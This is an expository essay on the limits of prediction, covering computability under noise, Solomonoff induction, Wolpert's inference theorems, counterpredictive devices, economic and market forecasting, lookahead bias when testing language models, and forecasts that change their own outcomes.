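Real systems are also noisy. Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2012), in *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics*, studied systems that follow an exact law at each step and then jump at random to a point within a small distance $\varepsilon$. Without noise, some simple systems have long-run statistics that no computer can calculate, even though their laws are computable. Noise makes the trajectory harder to forecast, but it allows a computer to calculate the long-run statistics of any computable system confined to a bounded region, for almost every value of $\varepsilon$.

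Noise limits a system's memory, which Braverman, Schneider and Rojas (2015), in *Space-bounded Church-Turing thesis and computational tractability of closed systems*, define as the most information the system can carry from one moment to the next. On a line of length 1, noise of size $\varepsilon$ leaves about $1/\varepsilon$ positions that can be reliably distinguished, enough to store about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits. If noise moved the billiard ball by an atom's width at each step, a launching wall a metre long would have about ten billion distinguishable positions, or about 33 bits of memory.

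A computer with $S$ bits of memory has at most $2^S$ states. If it has not halted after $2^S$ steps, it must have repeated a state, and if its rules involve no chance, it will loop forever. For 33 bits that is 8.6 billion steps, which a laptop can check. The halting problem is unsolvable only for machines with unlimited memory.

Braverman and colleagues propose that a physical system's memory always limits what it can compute, and they prove versions of this for noisy systems in a bounded space. They have not proved that noise removes undecidability from every physical system. A system with unlimited space could compute reliably despite noise, as a computer could if someone kept adding memory.

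Researchers disagree about how much the undecidability results matter. David Wolpert, who studies the limits of knowledge, told Quanta Magazine that they are profound but "ultimately have no implications for humans". Other researchers say that scientists need infinite models, such as the continuous fluid that stands in for the ocean in climate simulations. Moore called it "sort of solipsistic" to deny that infinite problems exist just because life is finite. Wolpert's view fits forecasting better, because a forecaster can use a continuous model of the ocean without predicting what it would do over infinite time with no disturbance.

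### Uncomputable and merely expensive

Some problems are solvable in principle but not in practice. A machine with 300 bits of memory has about $2\times10^{90}$ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so waiting for a state to repeat is not a practical way to find out whether it halts. A halting oracle could answer immediately, so it would be much faster even for a finite machine. An ordinary superintelligence might also succeed by analysing the program, as human programmers do when they prove that software cannot get stuck. Turing's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but not proofs about particular ones.

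In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved that no algorithm can determine for every quantum material whether it has a spectral gap, a minimum amount of energy needed to move it out of its lowest energy state. Their proof uses an infinitely large grid of particles that behaves like a Turing machine. As Quanta Magazine notes, physicists can still calculate the gap for many specific atoms and materials.

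Quantum chemistry is a real problem where more computation would help a great deal. The laws that govern the electrons in a molecule are well known. Pratt (2008), in *Godel's First Incompleteness Theorem as it possibly relates to Physics*, cites a 1983 proof by John Baez that the behaviour of any number of quantum particles with electrical forces between them is computable. The calculations are difficult because describing 50 particles that can each be in two states takes up to $2^{50}$ numbers, or about $10^{15}$, and each extra particle doubles that maximum.

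Chemists therefore use approximations, and small errors matter because the speed of a reaction depends exponentially on the energy barrier the molecules must cross. At room temperature, an error of one kilocalorie per mole in that barrier changes the predicted speed about fivefold. For comparison, breaking a typical carbon–carbon bond takes about 85 kilocalories per mole. Better calculations could show which of thousands of possible catalysts is worth making.

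A hypercomputer could remove the calculation error, but a superintelligence would have to find more efficient methods or better machines. *Computing over the Reals* describes the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that an ordinary computer can imitate any physical system with roughly the same efficiency. Many researchers expect quantum computers to prove this thesis wrong, and simulating molecules is one of their most promising uses.

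Computation helps more with design problems like this than with most forecasts. The designer chooses the molecule, so there is no unknown starting state to measure. The designer also usually needs only an average reaction rate. Even an exact calculation would not predict which individual molecule will react first.

### The best way to learn from data

The chemist already knows the law, but in other fields the forecaster has to learn it from data. A hypercomputer could do this with a method that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. Suppose the data are a string of 0s and 1s. The forecaster considers every computer program whose output begins with the data seen so far, and gives each program of $\ell$ bits a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so shorter programs count for more. The forecaster's probability that the next digit is 1 is the share of the total weight that belongs to programs printing a 1 next.

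No Turing machine can calculate these probabilities exactly, because some programs run forever without printing another digit and no general method can identify them. A machine with a halting oracle could calculate them to any accuracy.

Solomonoff later proved a limit on the method's errors. Suppose that a computable probability law produces the data, and that the shortest program for this law is $K$ bits long. Let $p_t$ be the true probability that digit $t$ is 1, given the digits before it, and let $m_t$ be the forecaster's probability. Then

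$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\big[(m_t - p_t)^2\big] \;\leq\; \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K.$$

For a law that takes 1,000 bits to write down, the total is at most 347. On average, the forecaster's probability can therefore be wrong by more than ten percentage points at most about 35,000 times, even if the data never end. The theorem does not establish when these errors will occur, so a forecaster with little data and a complicated law to learn may still do badly. The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language.

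The method learns the probabilities of outcomes, but it cannot reduce the part of its log loss that comes from chance, called the irreducible error. The rest, the model error, totals at most $K$ bits over all time. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the forecast approaches 70%, but the log loss still averages about 0.88 bits per toss. The digits of π involve no chance, so the forecast approaches certainty about each digit.

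Even a deterministic law may not help if the data are too coarse. Suppose the level of the fish pond goes from $r$ to $4r(1-r)$ each week, and the forecaster learns only whether the pond is more or less than half full. If the starting level is drawn at random from the pond's long-run pattern, this record has the same statistics as tosses of a fair coin. Solomonoff's method would end up giving each outcome a 50% chance every week, and only a more precise count of the fish could improve on that.

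No computable method can do much better than Solomonoff induction, whose total log loss on any data exceeds that of a computable method by at most the length of that method's program in bits. A hypercomputer could improve on it by also considering programs that use its oracle, but only if the data came from an uncomputable source, such as Chaitin's constant.

### Can a forecaster know its own horizon?

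Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, claims that no algorithmic reasoning system can calculate its own prediction horizon for every chaotic system. If this were true, even a superintelligence might not know when to stop trusting its forecasts.

Ganguly himself gives a formula for the horizon, the usual one plus a constant. Anyone who knows the Lyapunov exponent, the initial error, the tolerance and that constant can calculate the horizon, as with the 6.6 weeks for the pond.

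Ganguly only sketches his argument for the claim. He says that the system would have to check, for every forecast length and starting state, whether its error stayed within the tolerance, and he links this check to the halting problem. To prove the link, he would have to show how to turn any program into such a check, and he does not. His own assumptions also weaken the argument. The halting problem is hard because a search may never end, but he assumes that errors grow at least exponentially, so a search for the first forecast that fails must end. For a bounded system with a known law, a computer can test forecasts of one week, then two, then three, until the error is too large. The only difficult case is an error that exactly equals the tolerance.

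Ganguly also relies on Kurt Gödel's theorem that a consistent system of reasoning that includes arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. But a forecaster's consistency is a separate question from whether its forecast of the pond is accurate. Ganguly asserts that for some system there must be a true statement about its forecasts that it cannot prove, but gives no example.

Moore showed that no algorithm can calculate the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which small errors grow, for every noise-free system, or even tell in every case whether the system is chaotic. So no program can work out, for every exact law, how far ahead the system can be predicted. Noise weakens this limit too, because the exponent can be calculated from a noisy system's long-run statistics, which Braverman and colleagues showed to be computable.

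Weather forecasters use paired model runs and the record of past forecasts to estimate how far ahead they can predict. Their estimate could be wrong if the model's errors grow at the wrong rate, as they seem to in some AI weather models, but better evidence about the atmosphere can correct it.

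## A machine that does the opposite of what is predicted

Storms and planets do not react to forecasts about them, but an electrician could build a lamp that does. Suppose the lamp has two buttons, "lit" and "dark". At one minute to noon, a forecaster has to press one to announce what the lamp will do at noon. Pressing "dark" closes the circuit, so the lamp lights. Pressing "lit" opens the circuit, so the lamp stays dark.

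Suppose the forecaster is Laplace's demon. If it presses "lit", the lamp stays dark, and if it presses "dark", the lamp lights, so either announcement is wrong. If it presses neither, it has not made an announcement. Let $p$ be 1 for an announcement of "lit" and 0 for "dark". The lamp's state at noon is then $1-p$, so a correct announcement would need $p = 1-p$, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies.

The set-up involves no chance. Anyone who sees which button the demon presses can predict the lamp with certainty, and so can the demon if it keeps its forecast private. It could write "dark" on a slip of paper, pocket it and press "lit", and the written forecast would be correct.

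Announcing a probability does not help the demon. Suppose a dial replaces the buttons, and the demon uses it to set the probability, from 0% to 100%, that the lamp will light. The lamp lights whenever the setting is below 50%. The demon's best setting is exactly 50%, which leaves the lamp dark and gives a log loss of 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin. A setting of 60% gives a loss of 1.32 bits. Even with complete information and a perfect model, the demon loses at least one bit every day.

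Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, calls such machines counterpredictive devices. Her example is a box that flashes green when someone feeds it the prediction "red", and red when the prediction is "green". Anyone can do the same by asking a friend to predict what they will do next and then doing the opposite.

### Telling people what they will do

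Ismael traces the puzzle to the philosophers Karl Popper and Michael Scriven and the brain researcher Donald MacKay. In 1950 Popper argued that prediction has limits even in classical physics, partly to show that quantum theory was less of a break with the past than people thought. MacKay's 1960 argument was about choices. Suppose a scientist could read your brain and work out what you were about to choose. If you heard and believed the prediction, your brain would no longer be in the state the scientist had used to make it. The scientist could allow for this change, but would then have a different prediction to tell you.

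In Scriven's 1965 version, the predictor doesn't have to announce its prediction. The person has the same information as the predictor, repeats its calculation and does the opposite of the result. A lamp could do this too, if it contained a copy of the demon's program and data. The prediction would then be wrong even if it stayed on a slip of paper in the demon's pocket, provided the lamp finished calculating before noon.

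Computing power matters in Scriven's version because the lamp and the demon must simulate each other, and if each tries to follow the other's calculation step by step, neither can finish. A demon with far more computing power than the lamp can avoid the problem, since the lamp cannot reproduce its forecast. Likewise, people could not defy a superintelligence's forecast by working it out themselves, because the calculation would be far beyond their abilities. They could easily defy it if they heard the result, though, and Ismael points out that giving the predictor more computing power would not change that.

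The blog post *Laplace's Demon* discusses a one-page proof by Josef Rukavicka, who concludes that no device can predict the future. In the proof, a person asks a device whether they will watch television or listen to the radio this evening, then does the one it didn't predict. The post objects that Rukavicka assumes the prediction arrives in time and that people are free to choose, which a determinist might deny. One reader replied that free choice is unnecessary, because a machine that answers "no" to "yes" and "yes" to "no" would also work. Another pointed out that some predictions are hard to defy, such as one that you will spend the evening helping your daughter move out of her flooded house.

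### Wolpert's theorem

The demon could avoid the lamp by refusing to make predictions about it. The computer scientist David Wolpert proved that every predictor inside the universe would still fail on some question. In *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007), he begins with the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. Each history $u$ covers all of space and time. Two functions describe a predictor:

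- The set-up function $X(u)$ gives the way someone has configured the predictor in that history, including its data, its program and the question it has to answer.
- The conclusion function $Y(u)$ gives its answer, which is 1 for yes and $-1$ for no. Each answer must occur in at least one history.

The quantity to predict, such as the state of the sky at noon, is another function, $\Gamma(u)$. The predictor infers $\Gamma$ if, for every value $\gamma$ that $\Gamma$ can take, some set-up $x$ guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is $\Gamma$ equal to $\gamma$?" In symbols, every history with $X(u) = x$ must satisfy

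$$Y(u) = 1 \iff \Gamma(u) = \gamma.$$

A later paper, Wolpert (2017), *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, includes an example with only three possible histories. If $\Gamma$ is the state of the sky, the example becomes:

| History | Set-up | Answer | Sky at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes | clear |
| b | 2 | no | clear |
| c | 1 | no | cloudy |

Set-up 1 stands for the question "Will the sky be clear?", and the predictor's answer is right in both histories where that set-up occurs, a and c. Set-up 2 stands for "Will the sky be cloudy?" It occurs only in history b, where the predictor's answer, "no", is right. The predictor therefore infers the state of the sky.

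This definition is generous because the predictor gets credit for the cloudy question even though no one ever asks it on a cloudy day. Wolpert also gives credit for answers that are correct by accident. Using such a lenient test makes his negative result stronger, since a predictor that fails it would also fail a stricter one.

A predictor cannot infer its own answer, $Y$. If $\Gamma = Y$, one of the questions it must answer is "Will your answer be no?" To answer correctly, it would need a set-up in which $Y(u) = 1$ (yes) exactly when $Y(u) = -1$ (no). No history $u$ satisfies this condition, so no such set-up exists.

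The same trick works with a question that seems to be about the outside world. Suppose the demon answers at eleven o'clock. Take every possible state of the universe at eleven in which its answer is "yes", and use the laws of physics to work out what each becomes by noon. Then ask the demon whether the universe at noon will be outside this set of noon states. If it answers "yes", it is wrong, because the universe will be inside the set. If it answers "no", it is also wrong, because the universe will be outside, as long as the laws never turn two different states into the same one, which Newton's laws never do. Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All* compares the demon's task to deciding whether "This statement is false" is true.

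Unlimited computing power does not help the demon, because the proof uses only its final answer, not how it reached that answer. A halting oracle would fail too, since the right answer depends on the reply. The demon would fail even if it had until after noon to reply, or if its program already contained the correct answer.

Adding more demons does not help either, because Wolpert's proof also applies to a team of demons treated as a single device. It does so even if another demon can answer the question that defeats the first, and Laplace appoints an overseer to send each question to a suitable demon.

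### Two predictors

Wolpert's other main result is that two distinguishable predictors cannot each infer the other's answer. Two predictors are distinguishable if every set-up of one can occur together with every set-up of the other.

To see why, suppose they could. Alice would then have a set-up that guarantees a correct answer to "Will Bob answer yes?", so $Y_A = Y_B$. Bob would have a set-up that guarantees a correct answer to "Will Alice answer no?", so $Y_B = -Y_A$. Since Alice and Bob are distinguishable, some history contains both set-ups. In that history $Y_A = Y_B = -Y_A$, which is impossible. If both answer "yes", for example, Alice is right and Bob is wrong. Every other combination also leaves exactly one of them wrong.

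One of two distinguishable devices may still be able to infer the other, but Wolpert proves that in any group of such devices, at most one can infer all the rest. He also proves that two distinguishable devices cannot each control the other, where control means forcing a quantity to take a chosen value while correctly concluding that it has that value.

Predictors that are right only some of the time face a similar limit. In Wolpert's simplest case, Alice and Bob each have two equally likely set-ups, and Alice's is independent of Bob's. Wolpert measures accuracy on a scale from 0 for pure guessing to 1 for perfect prediction, and shows that Alice's accuracy multiplied by Bob's cannot exceed 1/4. If they are equally good, each has an accuracy of at most 1/2, which means being right at most 75% of the time on average.

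### How much the theorem rules out

Wolpert's theorem guarantees that each predictor fails on at least one question, but not that it fails on many. The 2017 paper shows that if Alice can infer Bob, the two are distinguishable, and their answers do not simply match or oppose each other in every history, then Bob fails to infer at least three different yes-or-no quantities. That minimum is still tiny compared with the number of questions someone might ask about the future. Wolpert also shows that, for any one quantity, a device that can infer it is mathematically possible, though not that anyone could build it.

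Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, told Scientific American that the limit had always seemed "pretty obvious" to him, and he doubted that Laplace would have disagreed. A reader of *Laplace's Demon* remarked that few people would complain about a demon that could predict the stock market perfectly but failed on paradoxical questions. The theorem matters for forecasting only when the outcome depends on the forecast, so it gives little reason to doubt forecasts of, say, next week's rainfall.

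### Why an observer cannot record everything

A predictor inside a system also cannot have complete data about it. In 1995 Thomas Breuer proved that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. Suppose a room contains a computer with three bits of memory and a switch that can be up or down. The memory has 8 possible states and the room has 16, so each memory state can occur with the switch up or down. The computer could use one of its bits to record the switch, but would then have too few left to record the rest of its memory. Adding memory does not help, because each new bit is also part of the room.

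Counting states in this way works only for finite systems. Breuer's argument also covers infinite ones, such as a pointer that can take infinitely many positions on a continuous dial. If two states of the room differ somewhere but have the pointer in the same place, reading the pointer cannot tell them apart. The proof holds for classical and quantum systems, whether or not they involve chance.

A computer outside the room could record all 16 states. Even a computer inside may lack only a single bit, which may not affect the event the computer has to predict. The missing bit matters more in a chaotic system, but forecasters of such systems lack far more data than Breuer's theorem implies they must.

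### Predictors inside and outside the universe

These results do not show that the future is undetermined. In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) distinguish prediction by an external observer, who is outside the universe, from prediction by an embedded predictor, which is part of it. If the universe is deterministic, an external observer could in principle predict all its future states but an embedded predictor could not, so Laplace's demon would have to be outside the universe.

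Ismael adds that an embedded predictor could never collect the data it would need. Under Newton's laws, even everything a predictor has observed does not determine what happens tomorrow, because a body it has not observed could always arrive and interfere. The predictor would also have to know that there were no unobserved bodies.

Light now 26 billion kilometres away can reach the Earth in 24 hours and affect what happens here at this time tomorrow. According to relativity, nothing travels faster than light, so no one on Earth can learn about it before it arrives. Ismael concludes that no one can gather all the information that fixes an event early enough to announce a forecast for a machine to defy. A deterministic universe can therefore contain counterpredictive devices without contradiction.

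This explains why the lamp is no threat to determinism, but the demon's announcement fails mainly because it is one of the causes of what the lamp does. Distant light has almost no effect on a lamp on a table, and a demon with slightly incomplete data could still predict almost every other lamp in the world. Ismael describes how a forecaster who tried to allow for the effect of its own announcement would have to predict the announcement, change the forecast to fit, then predict the new announcement, and so on.

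Some philosophers have used the paradox to argue that determinism leaves room for free will. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) rejects this argument, maintaining that the paradox implies nothing about the nature of determinism or whether deterministic systems are predictable. The important distinction for forecasting is whether the forecast can affect the outcome, which does not depend on who is right about free will.

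### When the predictor has to act

The lamp cannot defeat a predictor that keeps its forecast secret, but a forecast is rarely useful unless someone acts on it, and the action can reveal it. Suppose a commander predicts that the enemy will take the northern road and sends troops to block it. If enemy scouts see the troops in time, the enemy can take the southern road instead, so the troops have the same effect as a button on the lamp. If the scouts see nothing, or see the troops too late, the forecast might as well have stayed in the demon's pocket. People can defy a forecast only if they find out about it, have time to respond, and are able and willing to do something else.

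A predictor can also allow for the response in advance. The demon knows that pressing "dark" will light the lamp and that pressing "lit" will keep it dark. Both conditional forecasts are correct, and the demon can use them to get whichever result it wants. A machine that always does the opposite of what is predicted is easy to control for anyone willing to announce a false prediction, but a human opponent who noticed the pattern could stop responding in that way.

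Wolpert uses a similar point against MacKay, who claimed that a prediction cannot take account of its own effect on whoever hears it. Wolpert replies that control engineers already deal with this kind of problem. A heating controller, for example, cannot predict a room's temperature without considering how it will set the heater. It can calculate what would happen with the heater on and with the heater off, and then choose. Ismael recommends the same method for people, who would treat their own decision as open, work out what would follow from each option, and form a firm expectation about the future only after choosing.

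She also points out that some forecasts come true because they are announced. If someone swapped the wires on the lamp, pressing "lit" would light it and pressing "dark" would keep it dark. Either announcement would then be correct, so the demon would have to choose by deciding whether it wanted the lamp on.

Most systems react to forecasts less strongly than either lamp. Ismael notes that a forecaster can almost entirely ignore the effect of a forecast when predicting the tides in New Zealand, but not when publishing election forecasts, which can change who turns out to vote. Even when people react to a forecast, the forecaster can sometimes find a figure that comes true after everyone has responded to it.

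## Recessions, share prices and published forecasts

An economy resembles the atmosphere in that forecasters can measure its present state only roughly and outside events can disturb it. Unlike the atmosphere, an economy is also reflexive, meaning that the people in it react to forecasts about it. Economists have a poor record of forecasting recessions, but reflexivity is only one possible reason.

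### How many recessions forecasters foresaw

*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), compares growth forecasts with outcomes in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. It defines a recession as a calendar year in which a country's output fell, which happened in 153 of 1,306 cases, or about 12%. Its main forecast is the average of private forecasters' figures, which Consensus Economics publishes every month.

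| Date of forecast | Recessions foreseen (of 153) | False alarms (in 1,153 other years) | Average overestimate of growth in recession years |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 5.9 points |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 4.8 points |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 2.0 points |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 0.4 points |

The IMF's forecasts did about as well and predicted six of the 153 recessions in April of the year before. The economist Andrew Brigden examined IMF forecasts back to 1988 and found that the IMF had never forecast a recession in a developed economy more than a few months ahead (quoted in BNN Bloomberg, 2019).

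These counts make the forecasters look worse than they were, because a forecast of growth does not rule out a recession. Suppose a country has a 20% chance of a 3% fall in output and an 80% chance of 3% growth. The average is 1.8% growth. A forecaster who knew the odds exactly and published the average would, by this count, miss every such recession. The table therefore shows that forecasters rarely have enough information a year ahead to make a recession the most likely outcome, but not that they use their information badly.

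An and colleagues did find some evidence of that. Forecasters tended to lower their figures in a series of small steps. If one cut makes another cut next month more likely, the forecasters have not used everything they know. They may also have poor incentives, since a forecaster who is alone in predicting a recession may lose more reputation by being wrong than they would gain by being right. Forecasters underestimated strong booms too, so they were not simply reluctant to give bad news.

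Since 2020, forecasters have both missed recessions and predicted ones that did not happen. In January 2020 the IMF forecast that the world economy would grow by 3.3% that year, but the pandemic made it shrink by about 3%. In October 2022 the IMF forecast that output would fall in Germany, Italy and Russia in 2023. Output fell in Germany but grew in Italy and Russia.

The best-known false alarm was in the United States, where the central bank was raising interest rates quickly to reduce inflation. In October 2022, Bloomberg Economics put the chance of a recession within 12 months at 100% (Axios, *Why everyone was so wrong about the 2023 economy*, 2023). Two months later, 85% of economists in one poll predicted a recession (Cowen, *Why So Many Economists Were Wrong About Recession*, 2023). The consensus odds stayed at 65% for most of 2023 (Fortune, 2023), but no recession came.

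A forecast of 65% may have been reasonable, because events with a 65% chance fail to happen 35% of the time. Its log loss, a penalty that grows as the probability given to the actual outcome shrinks, was 1.5 bits. A forecaster who knew only that economies are in recession about 12% of the time, and forecast 12%, would have had a log loss of 0.2 bits. Bloomberg Economics' forecast of 100% has an infinite log loss, because it gave the actual outcome no chance.

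### Old data, shocks and broken patterns

An and colleagues suggest that forecasters may lack good data or good models, or that recessions may follow events that are hard to predict. They do not determine how much each matters, but more computation would help with some of these problems much more than with others.

An economic forecast starts from economic data, which arrive late. Statistical agencies publish the first figures for a quarter's output weeks after it ends and revise them for years. In January 2009 the US government estimated that output had fallen at an annual rate of 3.8% in the last quarter of 2008. It now puts the fall at more than 8%. In April 2012 Britain's statistics office announced that the country was back in recession. In June 2013 it revised a fall of 0.1% in one quarter to no change, so the period no longer counted as a recession.

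A superintelligence could probably estimate the present state of the economy better by combining indirect evidence, such as card payments and electricity use. This would especially help forecasts a few months ahead. Even in October of the recession year, the consensus missed 35 of the 153 recessions. But no calculation can recover spending and hiring decisions that left no trace in any available record, though better data collection could leave fewer decisions unrecorded.

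Shocks from outside the economy are harder to predict. To foresee the recession of 2020 a year ahead, a forecaster would have had to predict when a new virus would start to spread among people. More computation might improve estimates of the chance of a pandemic in any one year, or show which countries' economies it would damage most, but neither would reveal when it would start. Financial crises are also hard to predict, but they do not seem to explain most of the misses. When An and colleagues left out recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis, the forecasters' record looked much the same.

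Economies also change their patterns. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976) that patterns in past data depend partly on the policies people expected at the time, so they can break down when policy changes. Suppose that unemployment is 5% when inflation matches people's expectations, and half a point lower for every point of inflation above that. If people expect 2% inflation, unemployment is

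$$u = 5 - 0.5(\pi - 2),$$

where $\pi$ is inflation and both are in percent. Past data would therefore show that 6% inflation goes with 3% unemployment. A government might aim for 6% inflation to get that result, and it would work at first. But once people expected 6%, unemployment would return to 5%, and the government would have higher inflation with nothing to show for it.

More data from the years of 2% inflation would make the forecaster more confident in the wrong prediction. A hypercomputer that found the best possible fit to those data would make the same mistake. Lucas's remedy was to model how people form expectations and make decisions. A superintelligence might gain a great deal from this approach, because it could use evidence from other countries and other policy changes to find a better model.

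The econometrician David Hendry attributes many of the largest forecasting failures to shifts in the mean, the level around which a quantity varies. If growth has averaged 4% for decades and then settles around 2%, a model that expects half of any departure from the old average to disappear within a year will forecast 3% when growth is 2%. Its forecasts will be about a percentage point too high year after year. The crude forecast that next year's growth will be the same as this year's would be right on average.

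Recognising such a shift takes time, however well the forecaster calculates. If growth normally varies by about two points from year to year, the average of four years' figures is uncertain by about one point, so it would take about four years of annual data to be reasonably confident that the average had fallen by two points. Monthly data, or knowledge of what caused the shift, could shorten the wait.

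Some causes are visible in advance. *LGB+* (2026), which compares statistical models, machine-learning models and a survey of professional forecasters, notes that the professionals have an edge when a change of policy alters how the economy behaves. They can read that a central bank has changed its aims before the change appears in the economic data. A language model can read the announcement too, so people may not keep this advantage.

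### News that is already in the price

A company's share price is in effect a forecast of its future profits, and anyone who thinks the forecast is wrong can bet against it. Traders therefore have a direct incentive to use any information they can get about the company.

Paul Samuelson worked out a consequence of this in *Proof That Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly* (1965). Suppose a company is waiting for a regulator to decide whether it can sell a new drug. The share will be worth $100 if the regulator approves the drug and $40 if not, and traders consider the two equally likely. Leaving aside interest and any reward for taking risks, the price should be $70. If it were $65, traders would buy until it rose. When the decision comes, the price will jump up or down by $30, and no one who knows only what the traders know can predict which. In general,

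$$\mathbb{E}[P_{t+1} \mid I_t] = P_t,$$

where $P_t$ is today's price and $I_t$ is the information that traders have today. Price changes look random because traders have already acted on everything they could predict.

In *Efficient Capital Markets* (1970), Eugene Fama called a market efficient if its prices fully reflect the available information. He distinguished three kinds of efficiency, in which prices reflect only past prices, all public information, or private information as well. He found strong evidence for the first two, but company insiders were a clear exception to the third.

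Share prices can reflect an official economic figure before it is published. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier research showing that share prices react to how far a new figure differs from expectations, not to the figure itself. If economists expect inflation of 3.0% and the official figure is 3.0%, share prices should hardly move. Researchers measure the reaction from five minutes before an announcement to thirty minutes after it, because other important news is unlikely to arrive in so short a time.

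Samuelson's result applies only to someone with the same information as the market, so it does not limit a superintelligence in the way that chaos does. A trader who has better information, or draws better conclusions from the same information, can predict price changes.

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that some profit must remain for traders who research companies. Suppose researching a company costs $1 million a year. If the share price already reflected everything the research could reveal, no one would pay for the research. But then no one would trade on its findings, and the price would stop reflecting them. The price must therefore be wrong often enough for research to pay for itself. A superintelligence that could do the same research for a hundredth of the cost would at first make large profits. If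 its competitors had similar systems, their trading would remove most of the remaining pricing errors.

### A predictor that trades

Even without competitors, a superior predictor uses up its advantage by trading on it. Suppose a share costs $100 today, and the predictor knows it will be worth $110 tomorrow, when the company publishes its results. Every 100,000 shares the predictor buys raise the price by $1. If it gradually buys a million shares, the price reaches $110 and stays there when the results come out. The predictor will have paid $105 a share on average, for a profit of $5 million. Buying more would earn nothing, so it cannot make more than $5 million from this forecast, however much money it has.

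If the price is wrong by $g$ and each share bought raises it by $k$, the largest profit is

$$\frac{g^2}{2k}.$$

Here $g$ is 10 and $k$ is $1/100{,}000$. If the price were wrong by only $5, the profit would be a quarter as large. The predictor may earn less than this, because other traders may notice the rising price and start buying too.

A predictor can also make money in the stock market with forecasts only slightly better than chance. Suppose a share rises or falls by 1% every day with equal probability, and a predictor is right about the direction 55% of the time. Its R-squared, the fraction of the variation in an outcome that a prediction accounts for, is only 0.01. If it bets the same sum every day for 250 trading days, it will gain 25% of that sum on average and has about a 94% chance of ending the year ahead. Trading costs of 0.1% of the sum each day would cancel the average gain.

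According to Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), Renaissance Technologies' Medallion hedge fund made an average of 66% a year before fees between 1988 and 2018. One of the firm's executives said it was right on 50.75% of its trades. The firm paid out profits to keep the fund at about $10 billion, because a larger fund would have moved prices too much. A superintelligence could therefore become very rich from forecasts only slightly better than chance, but its wealth would be weak evidence that it could predict any particular event.

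### Language models that may remember the answer

Large language models seem well suited to economic forecasting because they can combine statistics with news reports and official statements. But testing them on past events is difficult because their training data may include the outcomes. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) reports that a model asked for past economic and financial figures often reproduced them almost exactly. Hiding identifying details or telling the model to ignore later information did not prevent this.

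Such recall can make a trading method look much better than it is. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) describes FINSABER, a testing framework that controls for information from the future and survivorship bias, which comes from testing a method only on companies that survived. With both controls, much of the extra profit from trading with language models disappeared.

*AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) uses several tests to separate reasoning from memory in currency forecasts. One compares GPT-4o with the older GPT-3.5 over a period that only GPT-4o's training covered. Another builds a portfolio from the model's memory of past currency returns and uses it as a benchmark for the model's forecasts. The simplest solution, according to *Fake Date Tests* (2026), is to test models only on periods after their release.

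Zhao and colleagues did this for six months with four models from 2025: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3. Every hour, each model searched the web and estimated the next official value of 16 US indicators, such as inflation, output and unemployment, stopping when the official figure came out. As a check, the researchers also let the models continue for five days after that. The estimates jumped to the published values, which shows how easily a test with access to the answers could mislead.

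The researchers scored the estimates by how well they predicted the movement of share prices at each announcement. A forecaster who only repeated the professional consensus would score zero. GPT-5, the best of the four models, tied with the consensus overall, though results varied a lot between indicators. The researchers looked for signs that the models had copied the consensus and found none.

This is a good result for a system that costs far less than a panel of economists, but a trader could not make money from it as the predictor with the $110 share did, because a forecast that matches the consensus is already reflected in the price. In a second test, the researchers simulated a $1 bet every hour on a prediction market, where each contract pays $1 if the official figure falls in a certain range. A winning contract bought for 25 cents returns $4 for every dollar bet, while one bought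 for 95 cents returns only $1.05. A model therefore earns much only when it is right and the other bettors are wrong. Several models did about as well as the US central bank's estimates for output and unemployment.

These tests cover estimates of the recent past and the next few weeks, so they do not show whether a language model could predict a recession a year ahead. Testing that on live events would take a long time, because economies are in recession only about one year in eight.

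### Forecasts that come true after publication

A trader can keep a forecast secret, but governments and central banks often publish theirs. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that publication made accurate economic forecasting impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change people's behaviour and so change the outcome it predicted.

Over-optimistic forecasts can help cause recessions. Beaudry and Willems (2018), in *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism*, found that recessions were more likely in countries for which the IMF's growth forecasts had been too optimistic. Because those countries might have been heading for trouble anyway, Beaudry and Willems used differences in how optimistic the IMF officials in charge of each country tend to be. Over-optimism still led to more recessions, apparently because governments and households borrowed too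 much.

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election forecasts the same year, answered arguments like Morgenstern's. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain the proof in *Performative Prediction*. Let $p$ be the published forecast of a party's share of the vote, from 0 to 1, and let $R(p)$ be the share the party gets after voters have seen the forecast. A correct forecast satisfies $R(p) = p$. The result cannot be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1. If $R$ is continuous, so that a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the result, then at least one forecast from 0 to 1 must equal its result. Such a forecast is called a fixed point.

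Suppose a party would win 60% of the vote if no one published a forecast. A forecast of victory makes some of its supporters stay at home, so that

$$R(p) = 0.60 - 0.4(p - 0.50).$$

If the forecaster publishes 60%, the party gets 56%. If the forecaster had published 56%, the party would have got 57.6%. The correct forecast is about 57.1%, because the party then gets 57.1%. A forecaster who knows the formula can find this figure by calculating the result of publishing 60%, then the result of publishing that new figure, and so on. The successive figures are 60, 56, 57.6, 57.0 and 57.2, and they soon settle at about 57.1.

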